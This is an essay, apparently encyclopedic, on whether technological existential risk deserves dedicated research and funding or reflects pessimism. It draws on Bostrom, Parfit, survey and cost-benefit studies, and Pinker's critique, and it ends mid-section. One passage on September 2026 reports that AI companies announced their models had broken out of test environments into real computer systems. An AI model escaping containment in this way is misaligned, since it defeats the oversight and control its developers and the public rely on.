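# Existential risk from technology: whether it deserves dedicated attention, and whether the concern is pessimism

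## What existential risk and technological pessimism mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its academic meaning in the early 2000s. Most of the existential risks that researchers now discuss come from technology, above all nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence. Some people think these risks should have their own research, funding and institutions. Others reply that the concern is technological pessimism, and that such pessimism is mistaken or harmful. Technological pessimism here means either the view that technology does more harm than good or a settled tendency to expect harm from it. The dispute goes back at least to the hydrogen bomb, and AI brought it to a mass audience in the autumn of 2026.

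### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. The paper defines existential risks as those where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extends the scale to include harms affecting all or almost all future generations.

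Extinction is the simplest existential outcome. One of Bostrom's examples is a doomsday virus that somebody designs to combine a long latent period with high mortality. Unrecoverable collapse is also existential, although people survive it. For example, a nuclear war could destroy industrial civilisation and leave the survivors' descendants to live by farming for as long as the species lasts. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but is not existential, because recovery is possible. An example is a pandemic that kills a third of all people but leaves the rest with their knowledge, tools and farmland.

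A collapse differs from an existential catastrophe in whether humanity eventually recovers, not in how many people die. A war that killed half of humanity could be either, depending on what the survivors managed over the following centuries, and nobody alive at the time would know which. Bostrom thought that people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who calls a particular disaster permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail. In the 2002 paper, he also did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, however terrible it would be for the cities it hit.

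"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the people in charge had to decide using the knowledge they had. That seems right as an account of decisions, but it means that any such danger counts as an existential risk until someone rules it out, and the remaining disagreement is about how probable it is.

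"Potential" is the more contestable word. For Bostrom it includes technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum achievable. A comfortable world that permanently stopped inventing, perhaps because a stable global regime blocked new technology, would therefore also be an existential catastrophe. Many people who fear extinction would disagree, but someone hostile to technology would be unlikely to define existential risk this way.

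### What dedicated attention would consist of

Safety regulators ordinarily handle one technology at a time and learn from its failures. After an airliner crashes, investigators find the faulty part and the regulator orders every airline to replace it. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, argued that this method fails when the first failure could be one humanity never recovers from. He added that human institutions and fears developed through long experience with smaller hazards, such as epidemics and car accidents, and that markets may undersupply safety from extinction because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays.

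Dedicated attention means research, money, institutions or laws aimed at existential risks as a class, beyond the safety work on each technology. It covers a wide range of measures, and a person can support some and strongly oppose others. In 2002, Bostrom proposed studies of particular risks and of the problems they share, such as how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. He also called for an international framework to divide the costs, more funding for surveys of near-Earth asteroids, and a public watchdog with the authority to commission advance reviews of hazardous physics experiments. Under a policy he called differential technological development, governments and funders would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors arrive before the weapons they guard against. He also asked states to stay ready, as a last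 resort, to use pre-emptive force against a country that kept developing a technology able to destroy the biosphere.

Work on existential risk overlaps with ordinary safety work. Bostrom himself says that the measures that would reduce the risk of an existential pandemic are the same ones that contain smaller epidemics: disease monitoring, stocks of antidotes and quarantine drills. A health ministry already has everyday reasons to pay for all of them. Concern about extinction would be a reason to spend more on them, and to make someone responsible for finding hazards that no ministry covers.

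### Four meanings of "pessimism"

*A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, describes technological pessimists as people who question the overall value of technological progress. It describes technological optimists as people who say that we are much better off than ever before, largely because of innovation, but admit that some technologies have turned out badly. People who call worry about existential risk "pessimistic" often mean something else.

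People who call concern about existential risk pessimistic may mean a forecast that a bad outcome is likely, or much more likely than most people think. They may mean a habit of expecting the worst, or a judgement that technology is harmful on balance. They may also mean a policy, the precautionary principle, which restricts an activity that might be very harmful until someone shows that it is safe.

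A person can hold any one of these without the others. An engineer might put the chance of a technological catastrophe this century at one in four, yet be cheerful by nature, think technology the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and oppose restrictions because she expects them to fail. Bostrom came close to this position in 2002, though he favoured restricting some technologies. He thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but in the same section he wrote, "We should not blame civilization or technology". He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early because it could help against other dangers. It is debatable whether a 25% estimate makes someone a pessimist, since it leaves a 75% chance of survival.

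A person's temperament can also differ from their beliefs. A nervous flyer may know from the accident statistics that flying is safe, and board the plane despite being afraid. A cheerful person may judge technology harmful on balance because they believe cars, television and smartphones have made life lonelier and dirtier, yet see no threat to the species and want no new laws because they think adults should choose for themselves. Precaution is also compatible with optimism about a technology. A drug regulator holds back every new medicine until the trials are finished, including those its own staff expect to work, and people don't regard it as opposed to medicine.

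Different evidence bears on each of these. The evidence for or against a forecast comes from models and track records, while a verdict on technology as a whole depends on its long record of benefits and harms. The case for a precaution depends on what the restriction prevents and what people give up for it. Evidence about temperament belongs to psychology. It can be a reason to check a gloomy person's forecast more carefully, but it cannot show that the forecast is false.

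In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher follows Paul Prescott in treating pessimism as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes that someone maintains over time, committed to the view that the bad prevails over the good. He also follows Prescott in distinguishing pessimism from fatalism, the belief that the future is fixed and beyond human control, and from cynicism about human nature. Fatalism would undercut the case for dedicated attention, since there is little point in funding research on a disaster that no one can prevent.

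### From the hydrogen bomb to the Coxon resignation

The distinction between a recoverable disaster and a final one was in print long before Bostrom. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what nuclear war would do. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* notes "a guarded optimism" in the talk despite its gloom. The talk grew into Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which eleven scientists and thinkers signed, including Albert Einstein. They wrote that if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries. Fallout frightened them more. The tests at Bikini had shown that radioactive dust could travel much further than people had supposed, and a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could now be built. They warned that a war with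 many such bombs might bring "universal death".

The signatories wrote that no expert would call the worst outcome certain, but that it was possible and no one could rule it out. They reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They argued that governments had to renounce war, because an agreement that only banned the bombs would not survive the first weeks of fighting. They ended with the prospect of "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" if humanity chose it. This is conditional optimism, the view that the future can be very good, but only if people take certain steps. The manifesto led to a conference of scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 and, as Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) recounts, to a lasting international organisation named after the village.

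In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed a second way for a nuclear war to kill people far from any target. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and chill the land, causing harvests to fail. They called this nuclear winter. Sagan took the idea to newspapers and policymakers, and argued that human extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

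Both warnings concerned weapons that already existed, but in April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about technologies that mostly did not. His *Wired* essay "Why the future doesn't need us" covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a tiny machine might copy itself, and a small group could make one without a state's resources. Joy proposed relinquishment, or giving up some lines of research. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid soon answered with "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They objected that Joy had followed the technologies but left out society, where governments, markets and public protest shape what people build and how they use it. They accused Joy of gloom in the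 title itself, although Joy had spent a career making computers and was offering a forecast and a policy.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Joy, among others, for discussions, and added the category of existential risk. He ranked the ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. That changed fairly quickly. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) listed fourteen organisations in the field, some of them at leading universities and several with money from technology billionaires. Hecker also thought the researchers overlooked earlier work, since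 Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders had studied closely related questions in the decades after the Second World War. Oxford closed the best known of the institutes, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, in 2024. One of its researchers, the philosopher Toby Ord, had already published the field's most widely read general account, *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six and gave AI the largest share.

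Most of the public first encountered the argument in September 2026. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, said on the social platform X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that Coxon had been at Anthropic for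 four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared what the race would make companies do next.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, sensibly accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the laboratories believe, but denied that their technical skill makes them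 experts on how the rest of the world works or how a species might die.

On 20 September, less than two weeks after Coxon's posts, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker, known for books on human progress, had been calling AI doom scenarios preposterous. He declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he was fairly courteous but held to his position. The two have since continued the argument in writing, Alexander in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) and Pinker in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

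## The case for giving these risks their own attention

People want existential risks to have their own research, money and institutions for different reasons. Some care mainly about the enormous number of people who could live in the future, while others would want much the same spending even if nobody were ever born again. Their five main arguments concern learning from accidents, the value of the future, the dangers of technology compared with those of nature, the incentives of governments, and the lives of people alive today. Someone can reject any one of these arguments and still accept the rest.

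### Disasters that leave no second attempt

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that trial and error fails when the first disaster could be final, so society has to foresee the danger, win support for acting against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get its precautions right the first time. The argument holds only if some technology could cause such a disaster and smaller accidents along the way would not teach people enough to prevent it.

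Smaller accidents might teach us enough to prevent larger ones. A virus that escapes from a laboratory and kills a hundred people is a warning about the next one. Beckstead (2015) argued in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that for almost every danger, with the possible exception of advanced AI, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than one that kills everyone. If so, most catastrophes would leave survivors who could learn from what happened.

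Bostrom describes a kind of discovery whose danger people would learn too late, even if some of them survived. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. Nuclear weapons might have been like this, but they require fissile material, which is rare and expensive to produce. If people could have built them from ordinary materials, everyone would have learned of the danger from the first explosion, but the knowledge of how to build them would have remained, and in a large enough population somebody will use any destructive power that is available.

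Foresight can also fail because the people who assess a danger make mistakes. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that in one in a thousand of those cases the experiment would destroy the Earth. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Bostrom notes that for very unlikely disasters, most of the risk may come from the chance that the reassuring analysis is wrong. This is a good reason to pay for independent checks.

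The case for giving these risks their own attention is a weaker case for strict controls. Bostrom himself warned that few institutions can act well on dangers that have not yet appeared, and that governments could use speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thought a clumsy attempt at foresight could easily increase existential risk.

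### What extinction would cost besides the deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, though he expected most people to choose the first, which involves 99 times as many deaths. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of the 99% war could still have that future, but extinction would rule it out.

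The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would recover. Beckstead thought recovery from a very large catastrophe was more likely than not, but far from certain, because historians disagree about what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries and no disaster has severely tested that progress. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed roughly 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began. Leaving AI aside, Beckstead guessed that catastrophes with survivors threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does, because they are much more likely. If that is right, someone who cares about the future should work on both.

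Bostrom quantified Parfit's idea using expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future contains 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then have an expected value of a hundred million lives. If humanity also settles space and creates minds that run on computers, Bostrom's lower estimate rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

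From this he drew a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst possible result is always extinction, and maximin would imply that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can.

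These numbers depend on moral assumptions as much as on astronomy. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the outline of a doctoral dissertation, reduces those assumptions to four: that it matters that future people exist, that each further generation adds no less value than the last, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with a low probability and very high stakes. Beckstead accepted all four. Under different assumptions, the far future matters much less and causes such as health in poor countries look more urgent. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of this moral framework but argues that the stakes are far smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest.

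Other reasons to prevent extinction do not involve adding up lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who regarded the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, art and the search for a better society, and who thought people owe that project some loyalty. Others may feel a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. These views imply that extinction would be very bad, but they do not produce a figure like 10^16, so they leave more room for other priorities.

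Parfit's guess about public opinion was correct. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the step from 80% to 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups saw different versions of the question, and they repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

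| Version of the question | British people finding extinction uniquely bad | Americans finding extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

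Schubert and colleagues concluded that people think first of the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra version fits this explanation, since most people presumably feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans. The sterility version fits it less well, because it made no statistically significant difference among Americans.

The largest change came when the researchers told people that the future would have no war, crime or depression. This shows that most people accept Parfit's ranking if they first assume a very good future, but not that they expect one. In a separate American survey by the same team, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present. Among people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version found extinction uniquely bad even without that description of the future.

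A newer set of surveys found a similar gap between general concern and actual priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of American participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But a different group ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. In a further experiment, first asking people about a risk to a single city of a million lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked extinction no higher against other issues. Still, the median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on preventing extinction, far more than anyone spends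 now.

### Why technology worries researchers more than nature does

Humanity has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for its whole existence, and its survival so far limits how dangerous they can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Suppose natural causes give humanity the same small chance, m, of going extinct each year. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(-mT), where e is about 2.718.

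*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about e^(-200,000/14,000), or roughly one in a million. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, which is unlikely but quite possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore almost rule out an annual risk above 1 in 14,000 and think it is probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000.

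One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if it survived only by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long it takes a species to become capable of such research. In models where that step can happen by chance at any time, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a very dangerous world, most of the few species that developed science would have done so early, before something killed them, and would look back on a short history.

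The bias becomes severe only if science is practically impossible early on and practically guaranteed later, which the researchers find implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development was not fixed. Other evidence fits their bounds. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years.

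The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't apply to new technologies. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for about eighty of those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a new danger could exceed the bound, using President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural extinction risk.

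The upper limit on natural extinction risk per century is about 1 in 140 on the most cautious reading and 1 in 8,700 using the record of the whole genus. Compared with the genus-based limit, technology is the main source of risk if it adds even a few tenths of a percentage point per century. Toby Ord, a co-author of the study, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, which is between the two limits. He thinks engineered diseases and AI are much more dangerous. Critics dispute such estimates, and the fossil record cannot show who is right.

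Disease shows how a technology could remove a natural protection. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) reports that infectious disease accounted for fewer than 4% of 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500. A very deadly germ tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on, so evolution usually favours milder ones. A person designing a germ could try to make it both very deadly and easy to spread, and some laboratory experiments have already given pathogens dangerous new features. Technology can also lower natural risks, for instance by deflecting asteroids. But the Global Priorities Project points out that people cannot expect to already know how to control a new danger, so it wants research to start early.

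### Who pays for everyone's safety

Because safety from extinction is a global public good, each country has a reason to let others pay for it. If one country builds a defence against asteroids, the rest can rely on it, and one country's protection doesn't reduce another's. The world therefore spends less on safety than its people would choose to spend together. A city council can solve the same problem with street lighting by taxing everyone who uses the street, but no government can tax the whole world.

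Bostrom adds that most of those who would benefit from reducing these risks have not been born. Even a world government that answered to everyone alive would consider only a small part of the benefit. Future people might gladly pay the present generation to be more careful, but they have no way to.

Spending has been small, although in AI it is growing fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most useful ways of doing good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, estimates that the largest, Coefficient Giving, spent about $400 million in 2025 and will spend $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all the listed funders total just over $500 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, a few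 grants appear twice, and the list leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. For engineered diseases, Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the United States spent around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it unsuited to the worst threats.

A low figure does not prove that people spend too little. Even $1.8 billion would be too much if the risk were negligible or if spending could not reduce it. The public-goods argument explains why governments would probably underspend on a real danger, but deciding how much they should spend requires an estimate of what the safety is worth.

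### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley try to provide that estimate for the United States without assuming that future generations matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. This method relies on the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's range for this value in 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

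"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it calculates a 17% risk of one over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. For an average American, that means roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

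They then propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for unfamiliar germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world population is below nine billion, so if a global catastrophe occurs, an average person's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. The package would therefore reduce each American's risk of dying in one by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

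Because the money would be spent before the benefit arrives, Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. Counting only them, the package is worth $517 billion, still well above its cost.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-point figure is little more than a judgement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. But if the true effect were 0.075 points, the benefit to living Americans would fall slightly below $400 billion. The calculation also treats Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI as estimates of the risk of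 five billion deaths, although humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass killing.

Nearly all of the itemised spending would go towards biological threats, even though Ord estimates that AI is the larger danger. This helps the argument in one respect, because the pandemic measures are worth funding even without predicting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, reducing its annual probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. However, this calculation only supports ordinary public health spending and doesn't show that existential risks need dedicated attention.

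The results also complicate the public-goods argument. If the benefits to Americans alone exceed the cost, the United States should pay even if every other country refuses to, so free-riding between countries cannot fully explain low spending. Shulman and Thornley also point to domestic politics, where few voters know about these risks, politicians gain little from preventing something that most people do not expect, and anyone who campaigns for safety bears the burden personally while sharing the benefit with everybody.

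Shulman and Thornley prefer basing policy on cost-benefit analysis to basing it on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A government that gave full weight to 10^16 future lives would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. They think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy, because the most effective measures are also worth their cost to people alive now. Refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation are an exception, since they do little for most living people. But if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the future, that would provide $1.65 billion annually for such projects.

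The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 0.018, so a society should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

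In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending could eliminate up to half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of them. Jones calculated all of these results without placing any value on future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of current American GDP is more than $310 billion.

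Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety over a decade. Part of the gap arises because they ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its price, whereas Jones looks for the ideal total. But Jones reaches such a large total only by assuming that there are effective measures to spend it on. Nobody has data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes, and AI safety researchers probably couldn't make good use of $310 billion next year. His results support spending much more than the world does now, but they are a poor guide to how much more.

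### Whether tiny probabilities would take over

If a huge loss justifies action even when it is very improbable, then any story of a terrible enough catastrophe might seem to justify spending everything to prevent it. This objection is serious for Bostrom's version of the argument, in which a future of 10^16 lives or more can outweigh almost any present good. He conceded in a note that very small chances and infinite values raise problems he had not resolved. Beckstead went further and showed that answering the four moral questions in the way that favours prioritising existential risk implies spending everything on pursuing infinitely good outcomes, however unlikely, as long as they are possible.

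Beckstead's solution was a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can count. Under this limit, a future twice as large is not always twice as important, and a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit no longer outweighs everything else. The limit also has odd consequences, such as encouraging reckless gambles when things are already very bad. Beckstead thought that with a bounded utility function it was still plausible, but much less clear, that existential risk should come first.

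Cost-benefit analysis mostly avoids the problem, because it counts a limited number of lives and gives each a limited value. In Jones's model, a society should spend nothing if the risk is too low or too hard to reduce, and that was the result in 33% of his simulations. If his other baseline assumptions stay the same, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best level of spending to zero.

The effect of any single contribution is still tiny. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a million dollars lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 400 million. Because 330 million Americans share the benefit, that saves nearly half an American life on average, even without counting anyone in the far future. The calculation depends on the risk being roughly as large as they assume, and many critics think it is much smaller.

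## The case that the concern is technological pessimism

Steven Pinker is probably the best-known critic who thinks the risk is much smaller. His book on human progress, *Enlightenment Now* (2018), has a chapter called "Existential threats", which he adapted for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. He accepts that nuclear war and climate change are real dangers and far from solved, but he thinks other supposed threats are "figments of cultural and historical pessimism". He compares extinction by AI with the millennium bug, a programming shortcut that people feared would crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000.

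Pinker thinks the concern is pessimistic, both because the forecasts are far too grim and because they come from habits of mind that make people expect the worst. He doesn't say that the worriers are hostile to technology. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, another adaptation of the chapter, he writes that people who warned about overpopulation and pollution tended to be "romantics and Luddites", whereas those who warn about newer dangers are often scientists and technologists. He also doesn't oppose precautions in general, since he wants governments to take nuclear forces off alert and eventually abolish them. He objects to putting nuclear war and killer robots in the same category, and to funding institutes to find more threats to add to it.

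### Imagined disasters and a limited supply of worry

Pinker says that for decades people feared overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, and that they now also fear swarms of tiny robots, AI that turns people into raw materials, and teenagers who make a deadly virus in their bedrooms. Such a list can grow without limit, because adding to it takes only imagination.

He thinks a long list distorts people's judgement. People are bad at estimating small probabilities, so they judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. The more disasters they can picture, the more likely some disaster seems. Someone who expects a smooth holiday may feel less sure after a friend mentions lost luggage and airport strikes, although neither has become more likely.

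Pinker thinks experts share this weakness and have no data to correct it. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilisation ends, so a figure such as one in a thousand reflects only how confident somebody feels. His November 2026 essay discusses Alexander, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points".

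Pinker also distrusts the reasoning behind the numbers. In a comment in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. Each added step does make a scenario less likely. One that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has about an 11% chance of happening. But the steps in a real argument are rarely independent, and a disaster that could happen in several ways is more likely than any single scenario that leads to it.

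In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Émile Torres answers the chapter almost sentence by sentence. Torres cites an informal survey of experts whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%, but this does little to rebut Pinker, who would call the 19% a mood as well. Pinker concedes that "All we know is that very bad things can happen", and Torres argues more effectively that this much knowledge already justifies some modest research. Nobody can know that a probability is tiny without being able to estimate it. Pinker writes of "minuscule or unknown probabilities" as if both called for the same response, but a homeowner with no idea how likely a gas leak is should check the pipes, which would be unnecessary if they knew a leak was very unlikely.

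Pinker also argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He says that American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 President George W. Bush justified the invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. These examples count heavily against Bostrom's suggestion of pre-emptive force as a last resort, but much less against most of the other proposals. In both cases the government feared an enemy and responded with missiles or an invasion, whereas stockpiling vaccines for a pandemic that never comes would waste money without starting a war.

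He also worries that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for anxiety, so exotic threats may leave less for climate change and nuclear war. He does not measure this effect. Existential-risk researchers also list nuclear war as a risk, so some of the attention goes to a danger he wants people to take more seriously.

Pinker thinks the greatest harm is fatalism. If people come to believe that humanity is "screwed", they may see no point in giving anything up to prevent disaster. He takes the word from a 2016 *New York Times* review of a book about nuclear weapons, in which the reviewer predicted that somebody would use one again. His other evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that, with such a bleak outlook, people should concentrate on taking care of themselves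 and their loved ones. But Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, also found that about three quarters of all respondents agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future. Many must have agreed with both statements. Fear seems to make some people withdraw and others act, and the survey can't show which effect is larger.

### Whether gloom sounds clever

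Pinker suspects that predicting disaster helps a person's reputation. He writes that people who spread fear seem serious and responsible, while measured people seem complacent and naive. He made the same complaint in an interview with McCabe (2018), *It's not as bad as you think*, saying that people applaud a speaker who says the world is going to hell and give a funny look to one who says things aren't so bad.

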